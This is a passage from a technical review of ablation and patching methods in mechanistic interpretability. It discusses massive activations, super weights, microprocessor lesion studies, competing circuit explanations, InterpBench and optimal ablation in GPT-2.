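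A component's output may also be constant across the chosen prompts but vary on others. A component whose output depends on the language of a text looks constant in an experiment that uses only English. In Mistral-7B, a 2023 language model, a few extremely large activations occur at the first full stop. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that these move to the start of the text if it begins with a special start marker. If every prompt in an experiment began with the marker, their location would look like a fixed property of the model.

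Finally, a component's output may vary from input to input and be needed for every task, perhaps because the component puts each token into a form that all later layers can use. A researcher who removes it and tests only one task may conclude that it has a special role in that task, but the result shows only that the network cannot run properly without it.

| Output of the component | Patching between the chosen prompts | Resampling from varied text | Zero ablation |
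|---|---|---|---|
| Constant on all inputs | No effect | No effect | Large if later layers rely on the constant |
| Constant on the chosen prompts only | No effect | An effect if the network uses the variation | Depends on the level |
| Varies, and every task needs it | An effect on most pairs | Large | Large on every task |

### Massive activations

The clearest evidence of constants that a language model depends on comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024). *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that a handful of numbers in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. LLaMA2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has at most four. The largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. These large values appear in two fixed dimensions of the stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They emerge abruptly in layer 2 and stay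 almost constant until layer 30.

Their values also change little between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest in the smaller model averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the mean. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the mean. By contrast, activations at the threshold of the top 1% by size in the smaller model averaged −0.14, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

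Sun and colleagues then set the massive activations to zero or to their means, only in the layer where they first appear. They measured accuracy on five tasks and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.

| | LLaMA2-7B: perplexity | LLaMA2-7B: accuracy | LLaMA2-13B: perplexity | LLaMA2-13B: accuracy |
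|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four activations of median size did no harm. Surveying LLaMA2-7B by mean ablation would have missed four other activations that the model needs to predict text at all.

The effect of mean ablation, however, depends on which activations are averaged. Sun and colleagues changed the activations where they occurred, so their test removed variation in the value but not in the location. If they had averaged a whole dimension over all 4,096 positions in a sequence, one value of 2,557 would have contributed only about 0.6 to the average. Mean ablation would then have been close to zero ablation, and presumably as destructive.

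These constants affect each layer through the normalisation step before it, which divides each token's vector by its overall size. In LLaMA2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the two largest massive activations alone would make the divisor about 46. A typical entry of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.004, leaving nearly the same sparse vector whatever the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise traces the near-constant vectors to normalisation. Setting the massive activations to zero removes the large divisor, so the token's other entries reach the next layer at a much greater size. The ablation therefore does more than remove a constant term, and the additive model doesn't describe its effect.

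Later attention heads direct most of their attention to these tokens, a pattern known as an attention sink. Sun and colleagues found that the heads retrieve nearly the same information from a sink for every token that attends to it, so the sink adds a constant vector to the heads' output. To test this explanation, they trained a small GPT-2 model with an explicit learned bias in each attention head. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations. This result is better evidence about the function of massive activations than the zero ablation, which showed only that the model needed them.

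Not every large language model fits this account. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found models in which suppressing massive activations does not cause a collapse, and others in which explicit biases do not remove them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that both massive activations and sinks emerge even in models whose MLPs have been replaced by attention layers. The order in which the two appear fits the idea that massive activations produce sinks. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and at the same layer in Llama. But sinks do not always depend on them. In one experiment in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a change to training suppressed the massive activations while the sinks persisted.

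Removing a component entirely can also be a poor guide to how the network responds to smaller changes. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), eliminating attention sinks consistently made the model worse, but weakening them moderately made it better. Zero ablation alone would have shown that the model depends on its sinks, but not that they were too strong.

### Single weights, weight pieces and dense features

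A weight is the same on every input, so patching it from one input to another would change nothing, and a researcher can only delete or change it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that deleting a single weight from a model with billions of weights can raise its perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. These "super weights" produce very large activations that persist through the later layers. In one model, restoring the large activation after deleting the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. This constant activation therefore accounts for a good part of the damage, but the weight must also have other effects.

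Pieces of weight matrices can behave similarly. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey split a four-layer language model's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces. Given "< u , v", the model assigned a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". Removing all the pieces that write the last attention layer's output except one, labelled L3.Attn.o:806, lowered this only to 0.498. Removing L3.Attn.o:806 essentially destroyed the prediction, though the paper doesn't report the resulting probability.

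Braun and colleagues call L3.Attn.o:806 a "bias", although it could easily be taken for a piece that closes brackets. They think it probably sets the typical size of later activations, because it strongly influences many later pieces. The result of deleting it is consistent with this but does not show that its output is constant, since deleting a varying piece that everything needs would look the same. Replacing its output with its average would help distinguish these possibilities. Keeping a similar piece one attention layer earlier and removing that layer's other outputs still brought the probability below 0.001 under the harshest test, so losing a bias cannot explain all the damage in that layer.

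Features that are almost always on need not be constant either. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, called latents, from a large dictionary. Most latents should be off on most tokens, but some, called dense latents, are on much of the time. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these are artifacts of the autoencoder's training by removing the directions they represent from the model's activations and training a new autoencoder on what was left. Few new dense latents appeared, which suggests that the directions belong to the model. Some dense latents track a token's position, and others track the model's uncertainty about the next token. Such a latent may be on for almost every token and still carry information in its value, so how often a component is active is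 a poor guide to whether patching will find it.

### What a zero score means

A zero score from patching or mean ablation shows only that the component carries no information that the output depends on for the prompts tested. Some image models have extra "register" tokens, which their inventors thought might collect information about the whole image. Sun and colleagues replaced all the register values in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. The largest model's accuracy stayed at 87.0%, and the accuracy of three smaller ones changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The registers may well be necessary, but the models did not need image-specific information from them to classify the images.

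A researcher would be wrong to take the same score to mean that the computation can do without the component. Explaining why the model answers "Mary" to one prompt and "John" to another requires the contrast between them, but a researcher who wants to shrink the model by deleting parts of it also needs to know what happens when the component's constant level of activity is removed.

Philosophers and lawyers make a similar distinction between causes and background conditions. A warehouse fire needs oxygen, but an investigator blames the dropped cigarette, because oxygen is also present in warehouses that don't burn. Hart and Honoré (1959), in *Causation in the Law*, point out that what counts as the cause depends on what is normal. If a factory normally keeps oxygen out of some process, a leak of oxygen would be the cause of a fire there. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls the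 assumed background a causal field. Someone who asks what caused a man's skin cancer may want to know why he has it now and did not before, or why he has it when other people exposed to the same radiation do not. In the second case, radiation is part of the background and cannot be the answer.

The reference distribution is the causal field of an ablation experiment. Anything constant across that distribution cannot explain differences within it, but can explain differences in a wider distribution where it varies. Lewis's counterfactual test, by contrast, counts both the oxygen and the cigarette as causes of a fire, since the fire would not have happened without either. Zero ablation resembles that test, but the absence of oxygen is a well-defined physical state, while zero is just another activation value, which the network may never have encountered.

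### Finding what the contrast misses

Before intervening, researchers can record each component's mean and spread over varied text. If a component varies on that text but not on the task's prompts, they can resample from the wider set or choose a pair of prompts on which the component differs. In Mistral-7B, the same prompt with and without the start marker would be such a pair. Neither remedy helps if the component is constant on all natural input. Wider resampling also makes the result harder to interpret, because the replacement may change the topic, grammar and language at once. A pair that differs in one property is more informative, but choosing it requires some idea of what the component responds to.

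Zero ablation can reveal a true constant, and it is most useful alongside a replacement that preserves the constant. Researchers identified massive activations as biases because zero ablation was harmful and mean ablation was not. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, build a measure on a similar comparison. They swap a component's output for its value on another prompt, square the resulting change in the logit difference, average over prompts, and divide by twice the variance of the intact logit difference. They then compute the same index for zero ablation and subtract it. A positive result means that the wrong content does more harm than no content, and a negative result means the reverse.

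In the worked case, drawing the other prompt at random gives the following values.

| | Swap index | Zero index | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | 12.5 | −12.5 |
| a₂ | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The measure distinguishes the constant component from the one that carries the answer. But Guo and colleagues treat any index above 1 as a warning that the intervention may have pushed the network outside its normal range, and a₁ far exceeds that limit. Removing a constant the network needs can produce the same result as inserting a harmful replacement value. The difference also doesn't distinguish a component that is constant on all inputs from one that is constant only on the chosen prompts.

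When every task needs a component, varying one kind of content at a time helps show what the component conveys. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small's first MLP this way, intervening at the last token of prompts that ask for a fact about a subject. This MLP ranked ninth of 24 attention and MLP layers under zero ablation but first under swapping. Its swap index was 0.214 when the other prompt had a different subject and asked for a different kind of fact, 0.172 when the two prompts shared a subject, and 0.081 when they asked for the same kind of fact. At that position, the MLP therefore seems to convey mainly what kind of fact the prompt asks for. Attention layer 9 showed the reverse pattern, with its index falling from 0.067 to 0.014 when the prompts shared a subject.

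Researchers can also read a component's function from its weights, which does not require its output to vary. Braun and colleagues did this for two pieces of their model's layer 1 attention that were needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. One contributes to the query and the other to the key, the two vectors whose match determines how much a token attends to an earlier one. They used the weights and the usual sign of each piece's activation to calculate how strongly the two would interact at different distances. The interaction was strongest between nearby tokens in several heads, which suggested that the pair directs attention to recent tokens. To test this, they ablated the query pieces one at a time and measured where the heads attended, as well as what the model predicted. Only removing the nearly always-active piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens.

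## Tests on systems whose workings are known

When researchers ablate part of a language model, they have no independent account of how the model works to check their conclusions against. Some have therefore tried the same methods on systems that people designed, or on networks so small that a computer can test every candidate explanation.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and a simulation reproduces the state of each of its 3,510 transistors as it runs. Jonas and Kording damaged the simulated transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall each still displayed their first frame.

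| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

Damaging some of the 186 transistors stops Donkey Kong while the other two games start normally. This doesn't show that those transistors are specific to Donkey Kong, because they make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain operation before its first frame, damaging a transistor used for that operation stops only Donkey Kong. A fourth game might need the operation too, so the result depends on the choice of games as much as on the transistor.

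The 1,565 transistors with no effect are no easier to interpret. The test ended at the first frame, so it could not detect a transistor that matters only later in a game. The lesion also left each transistor permanently switched on rather than removing it, and for some transistors that may be close to their normal state. Holding the transistors off instead might have given different counts.

Jonas and Kording think they would have learned far more from lesions if they could have controlled which instructions the processor was executing, for example by making it repeat one arithmetic operation. Even then, they consider locating a function only a first step. A satisfying explanation of the processor would describe its registers, adders and instruction decoder, and how the output of each depends on its input.

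Jonas and Kording address the objection that a processor is not a brain. They grant that neurons are analogue, that a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor, and that evolution works very differently from a team of engineers. But they argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, it is deterministic, and experimenters can intervene on any part of the simulation.

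Artificial networks share most of these advantages, but they store task-specific information differently from a processor, and that difference matters more here. Donkey Kong is software that the chip reads from memory, so nothing in the chip's wiring is specific to the game. In a neural network, the same weights store what the network has learned about a task and carry out the computation, and training may well produce components that serve only one task. The microprocessor study shows that a selective effect is not enough to establish specialisation, but it is not evidence that specialised components are rare in neural networks.

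### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Lesioning the processor did not reveal the correct explanation of how it works. For a trained network, a great many explanations may all pass the usual tests.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough for them to list every possible circuit. For each circuit, they deleted the other neurons and connections and ran what remained on its own. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time.

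They then looked for ways to describe each circuit as a set of logic gates. A description was acceptable if each neuron's activations were consistent with its gate, but the same activations were often consistent with more than one gate. For example, a neuron might output 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one input is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. It is an OR gate if the boundary between "off" and "on" is at 0.3, and an AND gate if the boundary is at 0.7. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 acceptable descriptions each, or about 45,500 in all.

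Patching did not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching the network for neurons that carry its intermediate results. For example, a network can compute XOR as "at least one input, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The paper counts 56 such formulas up to a certain depth. The researchers accepted a match between algorithm and neurons if patching, which here meant swapping those neurons' activations between inputs, always changed the output as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on this network, but 159 matches passed, including some for each algorithm.

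These numbers grew with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons each to five, the median number of acceptable circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one acceptable circuit description. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search covered only the sparser circuits. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Attaching any of these to the intact earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network.

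Some of this multiplicity is harmless. The test did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 are probably smaller circuits with unnecessary components added, although Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the sparsest candidates did not single out one explanation. Others may be redundant mechanisms that the network runs in parallel. But a circuit can reproduce the behaviour on its own without being how the intact network produces it.

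How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network is enough for someone who wants only that, but a claim to have found the mechanism needs further evidence, including a causal reason for leaving out the components that the circuit omits. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which ablates the same components in the circuit and in the whole model, provides some evidence of this kind. The problem probably extends beyond toy networks, since the circuits that Chen and colleagues extracted from GPT-2 small differed from run to run.

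### Transformers with a circuit built in

Researchers cannot list every circuit in a transformer of any useful size, but they can choose the circuit in advance. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. Most of the weights and activations in such a transformer are zero, so it is very unlike a trained one. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs.

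Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a program to a particular attention head or MLP. During training, they replaced that component's activation with its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the program, and penalised any difference between the network's output and the program's. This trains the chosen components to carry out their assigned steps, but it doesn't stop the others from affecting the output. A network that should compute 3x + 2 in one component might do part of the calculation elsewhere without being penalised. They therefore also swapped the activations of the unassigned components and penalised any change in the output. They trained each of the main models until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example.

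The collection contains 86 transformers, one of which has a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the others. Each method ranks each transformer's connections, and its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen connection from the built-in circuit above a randomly chosen connection outside that circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

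| Method | How it finds the circuit | Score compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) | Removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold | |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients at several points | No significant difference |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | Learns by gradient descent which connections to keep | Significantly lower |
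| Subnetwork probing on components | Learns by gradient descent which components to keep | Significantly lower |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates the effect of patching each connection from a single gradient | Significantly lower |

A randomly chosen ACDC score beat a randomly chosen score for subnetwork probing on components about 74% of the time, counting each tie as half a win (p ≈ 0.0004). This figure ranged from 54% to 91% across the four comparisons. Earlier comparisons on fewer tasks, some using circuits that people had found by hand, had shown no clear difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. ACDC did worse on one transformer, where every method except plain attribution patching beat it.

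The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained these transformers. The strict training left very small gradients, which could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching scored low, though attribution patching with integrated gradients was not affected. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these small models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their explanation of the low scores weakens this argument, because gradients need not be so small in an ordinary language model.

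Even the built-in circuit is correct only under some kinds of ablation. The training penalised changes in the output when components were swapped between inputs, so a component outside the circuit could still contribute a constant value. Under mean ablation, only the circuit's components had an effect, but under zero ablation some of the others did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. These points may both be true if the network needs some of those constants. A search by zero ablation would then be scored lower for finding the components that supply them.

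*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on a standard set of models and tasks. The best were attribution methods and mask-optimisation methods, which learn which parts of the network to keep. This agrees with InterpBench's results for integrated gradients but not for subnetwork probing, which is a mask-optimisation method. However, InterpBench compares a circuit with the known answer, whereas *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes MIB's two circuit metrics as measures of faithfulness to the full model. The XOR network shows that many different circuits can be perfectly faithful, so a high faithfulness score does not establish that a method has found the circuit the network uses.

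Teams competed on the newer benchmark in 2025. Their scores combined faithfulness across circuits of different sizes. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, combining several methods was particularly effective, as was filtering out components whose contributions were unstable. Both benchmarks test whether a method can locate a circuit, which is only part of explaining it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can also explain what the components do and how they connect.

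### Redundancy built in on purpose

InterpBench is poorly suited to studying redundancy. Its networks are trained so that swapping an assigned component changes the output whenever the program's output would change. A duplicate elsewhere in the network would prevent this.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, trained a small transformer to contain duplicate components. It is given a number from 1 to 15 followed by an equals sign and must output the number again. Either of its two attention layers can copy the number to the final position, and the result then passes through one last matrix. During training, Vigouroux and Sharkey switched off each attention layer with probability 0.4, but never both at once, so each layer learned to copy the number without the other. The two layers form an OR gate, while the last matrix has no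 duplicate and serves as a comparison.

They used this transformer to test parameter decomposition, which splits weight matrices into simple pieces and, for each input, reproduces the output with as few pieces as possible. Their targeted version explains only a chosen set of inputs and puts whatever those inputs don't require into a remainder. When two copying mechanisms are available, minimising the number of pieces favours keeping one and discarding the other.

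To look for discarded duplicates, they removed each kept piece from the full model, and separately from a circuit containing only the kept pieces. A duplicate among the discarded pieces makes up for the loss in the full model but not in the circuit. They measured damage by the KL divergence, which is 0 when the damaged and original models make identical predictions. They flagged a piece if removing it raised the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the circuit. In the toy transformer, the test flagged many attention pieces, so the decomposition had left out their duplicates.

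This test improves on removing pairs of components because it removes the whole remainder at once. The researcher does not have to guess where the duplicates are, and the test should work for three or more copies as well as for two. But the full model must compensate almost completely for the loss of a piece. If removing the piece seriously damages the full model too, the two divergences are no longer comparable. Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that only a small fraction of pieces meet the conditions.

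They also applied the test to two language models. One decomposition covered how a four-layer model processes CSS, the code that controls how web pages look. The test flagged some of its pieces, and they call this preliminary evidence that the decomposition misses redundant mechanisms. The other decomposition covered how a 12-layer model completes the Python phrases "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". It appeared to capture all the relevant computation, but removing a piece often damaged the full model more than the circuit, so the test was less informative there.

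### A threshold that failed on new cases

The additive model behind Khemais's theorem on level and contrast predicts how a network will answer after a researcher removes parts of it. Khemais tested these predictions on five small transformers trained on the key-lookup task, in which a marker indicates whether the key is plain or disguised. The characteristic error is to decode a key when it is plain or to take it literally when it is disguised, so researchers can tell from the wrong answers which procedure the damaged network is following.

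In one network, Khemais edited an attention head in the first layer to remove the direction in which its activations differed between the formats. The network then wrongly decoded 93% of the plain keys but handled 96.3% of the disguised ones correctly. When Khemais also edited the MLP in the same layer, the network instead took 97.7% of the disguised keys literally and handled 99.7% of the plain ones correctly. A researcher who edited only the head might conclude that it is needed for plain keys, while one who edited both might conclude that they are needed only for disguised keys.

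In the additive model, this reversal cannot happen if each ablation removes the whole contrast between the formats and leaves their average score unchanged. But the larger ablation removed 6.3 logits from the average, which was originally only 4.2 logits from zero, and this was enough to reverse the favoured answer.

The additive model also ignores the effect of one edited component on another. Khemais measured this interaction as the largest difference, in logits, between the additive prediction and the edited network's actual score. A prediction counted as successful if it matched at least 90% of the network's answers and gave the rate of each characteristic error to within 10 percentage points. In the first 14 ablations, the interaction was at most 6.78 whenever the prediction succeeded and at least 9.95 whenever it failed. A threshold between these values looked usable for deciding when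 to trust the additive model.

Khemais then held the rule fixed and applied it to every combination of the important components in the five networks, which gave 39 ablations, 25 of them new. Nine of the 39 broke the rule, including six of the new ones, and seven fell inside the gap. Some predictions succeeded with interactions as large as 10.41, and others failed with interactions as small as 4.49. Three of the original 14 changed sides when Khemais measured them again on different inputs.

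Khemais withdrew the threshold but kept the weaker claim that predictions get worse as the interaction grows. The rank correlation was −0.85 in the 25 new ablations, about the same as in all 39. Khemais also divided the ablations with a nonzero interaction into thirds by the size of the interaction. The prediction succeeded in 7 of the 8 ablations with the smallest interactions, 6 of the 8 in the middle third and 1 of the 7 with the largest.

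The trend also appeared in a smaller transformer that had to find either the value for a key or the key for a value, with a correlation of −0.90 over 15 ablations. Khemais lowered the cut-off for counting a component as important because the original cut-off left only two components, and therefore only three possible ablations.

### How far the results carry over

A method's failure on a built system is easier to generalise than its success. If a lesion can stop only Donkey Kong in a chip that has no part devoted to that game, a selective effect cannot prove specialisation in other systems either. A success, however, may depend on a property of the built system that trained models lack.

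Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that interactions between a patched component and the rest of the network were negligible in most compiled transformers but large enough in GPT-2 to change the ranking of its attention heads. A method tested only on compiled transformers could therefore look reliable because these interactions rarely matter there.

InterpBench's transformers are closer to ordinarily trained ones than Tracr's are. Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers trained ordinarily on the same tasks, and found similar weights in the one matrix they plotted. When they ablated the components that ACDC had rejected, the accuracy of InterpBench's transformers correlated better with that of the ordinary transformers than the accuracy of Tracr's did. But the ordinary transformers were also small and performed one task each, so the result is weak evidence about language models,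 which perform many tasks with the same components.

Méloux and colleagues found more competing explanations in larger networks, but fewer in networks trained on several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates. Language models are larger than these toy networks and perform far more tasks, so the results don't settle whether language models allow more explanations or fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of competing explanations might disappear at scale, but think that anyone who believes this needs to show why.

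The copying transformer shows that a decomposition can miss duplicates, but not how common duplicates are, because Vigouroux and Sharkey forced it to learn the task twice. Only experiments on ordinary models can establish how common they are, and Vigouroux and Sharkey's CSS result is a tentative start. Numerical cut-offs probably generalize worst of all the results, since Khemais's threshold failed on further ablations of the same networks it was based on.

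## How the replacement value changes the result

In the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained for InterpBench, some components outside the built-in circuit had an effect under zero ablation but none under mean ablation. Ablation methods also disagree in ordinary networks, where researchers have no built-in circuit to check against. Several studies that varied only the ablation method, keeping the model and task fixed, found that the choice can change which components look important and how important they look.

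### Deletion and spoofing

A replacement value can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. Spoofing may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from the other components and put the later layers into a state that never arose in training.

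In one example, a classifier has two possible inputs, relies on one component to tell them apart, and always gives the right answer with certainty. If the network lost this information and gave each answer a probability of 0.5 to reflect the uncertainty, the KL divergence from its original prediction would be log 2, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the network gives the wrong answer with certainty and the divergence is infinite. The component conveys nothing about the true input in either case, so the extra damage is all due to spoofing, meaning that the inserted value misleads the rest of the network.

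Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, to measure the effect of deletion with as little spoofing as possible. All replacements that ignore the input delete the same information, and none gives a lower average loss than this constant, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing. They acknowledge that some of the optimal loss may still come from spoofing, since a component that always conveys something definite may have no neutral value.

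### A mean that never occurs

Suppose a component outputs h = 0 on half of all inputs and h = 10 on the other half. Its mean is 5, a value it never takes. Later layers can compute the distance d between h and 5 with two ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. The table gives the average squared change in the output for three versions of the later layers.

| Output | Intact values | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
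|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0 or 10 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| d | always 5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| h + 2d | 10 or 20 | 50 | 125 | 50 | 25 |

When the output is the component's value h, the mean of h is the best constant replacement. Li and Janson show that this holds more generally whenever the output is linear in the component, the loss is a squared distance, and the weight that later layers give the component is independent of its value.

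When the output is d, the component makes no difference in the intact network, because its values of 0 and 10 both give an output of 5. Mean ablation still changes the output from 5 to 0 on every input. This entire change is spoofing, so a researcher who used only mean ablation would mistake an irrelevant component for an important one.

When the output is h + 2d, losing the information raises the loss by 25. Zero and resample ablation each add another 25 through spoofing, and mean ablation adds 100. The best constants are −5 and 8⅓, which both give an output of 15, halfway between the two correct outputs. The component never takes these values either, so the optimal constant need not be a value that occurs naturally.

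Li and Janson also suggest training several constants and using the best one for each input. When the constants are 0 and 10, the loss is zero in all three networks, as it should be for a component that only sorts inputs into two classes.

### Optimal ablation in GPT-2

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs in turn while the model completed sentences that name two people. For comparison, they replaced each component's value with its value from a version of the same sentence that used three unrelated names. They measured loss as the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions.

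| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this loss (median component) | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Patching | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, spoofing accounts for two-thirds of the median component's loss under mean ablation and almost nine-tenths under zero ablation. Zero ablation might have looked even worse if Li and Janson had also ablated the first position, which holds the same padding token in every prompt and may serve as an attention sink.

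Optimal ablation isn't guaranteed to give a lower loss than patching, because the patched value comes from a sentence that shares most of its words with the original and so carries information about the original. Patching still raised the loss more on average. The two losses were close for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the gap.

Li and Janson regard patching as the best of the earlier methods, so they count its correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as evidence for optimal ablation. This support is moderate because patching also causes spoofing. The correlation of 0.590 for zero ablation matters more in practice because it means that the choice of replacement changes the ranking of the components, as Guo and colleagues also found.

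The choice of replacement value also matters when researchers test a circuit by replacing everything outside it. Li and Janson searched for the best circuits of various sizes among GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections. For circuits with 1,000 connections, the loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under patching, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resample ablation.

Li and Janson also scored the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for this task and for completing a range of years. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses only 29% lower than the hand-found circuit on the first task and 42% lower on the second. Under the other methods, a search found smaller circuits with losses 84–85% and 70–84% lower, respectively. Li and Janson reason that the earlier researchers studied the model so closely that they probably found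 the important components, so a measure that rates their circuits as poor is probably detecting spoofing.

Another possible explanation is that tuning the constants repairs damage as well as avoiding it. A full set of constants for GPT-2 small has about 18,000 adjustable numbers (64 for each head and 768 for each MLP). The search adjusts them to make the remaining circuit work, which might compensate for components the circuit lacks. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may elicit mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because a model would waste capacity by keeping many dormant mechanisms. But Chen and colleagues found evidence of redundant heads in GPT-2 small, so the possibility is hard to dismiss.

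A low optimal loss therefore shows that the rest of the network can perform well without the component's information about the input. It does not show that the network normally works without that information, or that it could perform well without the component's constant output.

The replacement value can change the apparent importance of components that the researcher leaves intact. Researchers use causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where a model stores facts. They corrupt the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restore the clean values of other components. The original method adds random noise to the subject's vectors. Li and Janson instead replaced those vectors with an optimised constant in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model.

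| | Noise | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the right answer after corruption (30.6% before) | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Greatest recovery from restoring five attention layers at the last token | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average recovery around layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

With noise, many layers seemed to help a little, whereas with the constant, a few helped a great deal and most hardly at all. The noise probably left some information about the subject in place, which would explain why the probability of the right answer fell less. The constant's sharper result is easier to interpret, but we can't tell whether it is correct because nobody knows where GPT-2 XL actually stores these facts.

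### How faithfulness scores move

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for completing sentences with the right name kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes, some of which gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower (p = 0.00001 when ablating whole components, not significant when ablating connections) |
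| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| Ablate at every token position instead of the positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only sentences that begin with the repeated name | Higher than with the other word order |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts instead of dividing one average by the other | Substantially higher |

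Ablating a component (a node) changes what every later component receives from it, whereas ablating a connection (an edge) changes what only one later component receives. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections at those positions, the test closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well over 100%. The connections they ablated must therefore, on balance, have pushed the model away from the right answer.

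To see the effect of averaging, suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, but the scores for the individual prompts are 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Some real prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model itself had almost no preference between the names. Even the middle half of the prompts had scores with a range of up to 50%. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

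Two other circuits showed similar sensitivity. One is in a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. When connections were ablated, this circuit scored much higher under mean ablation than under resample ablation. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions gave low scores, which suggests that relevant computation also happens at other positions.

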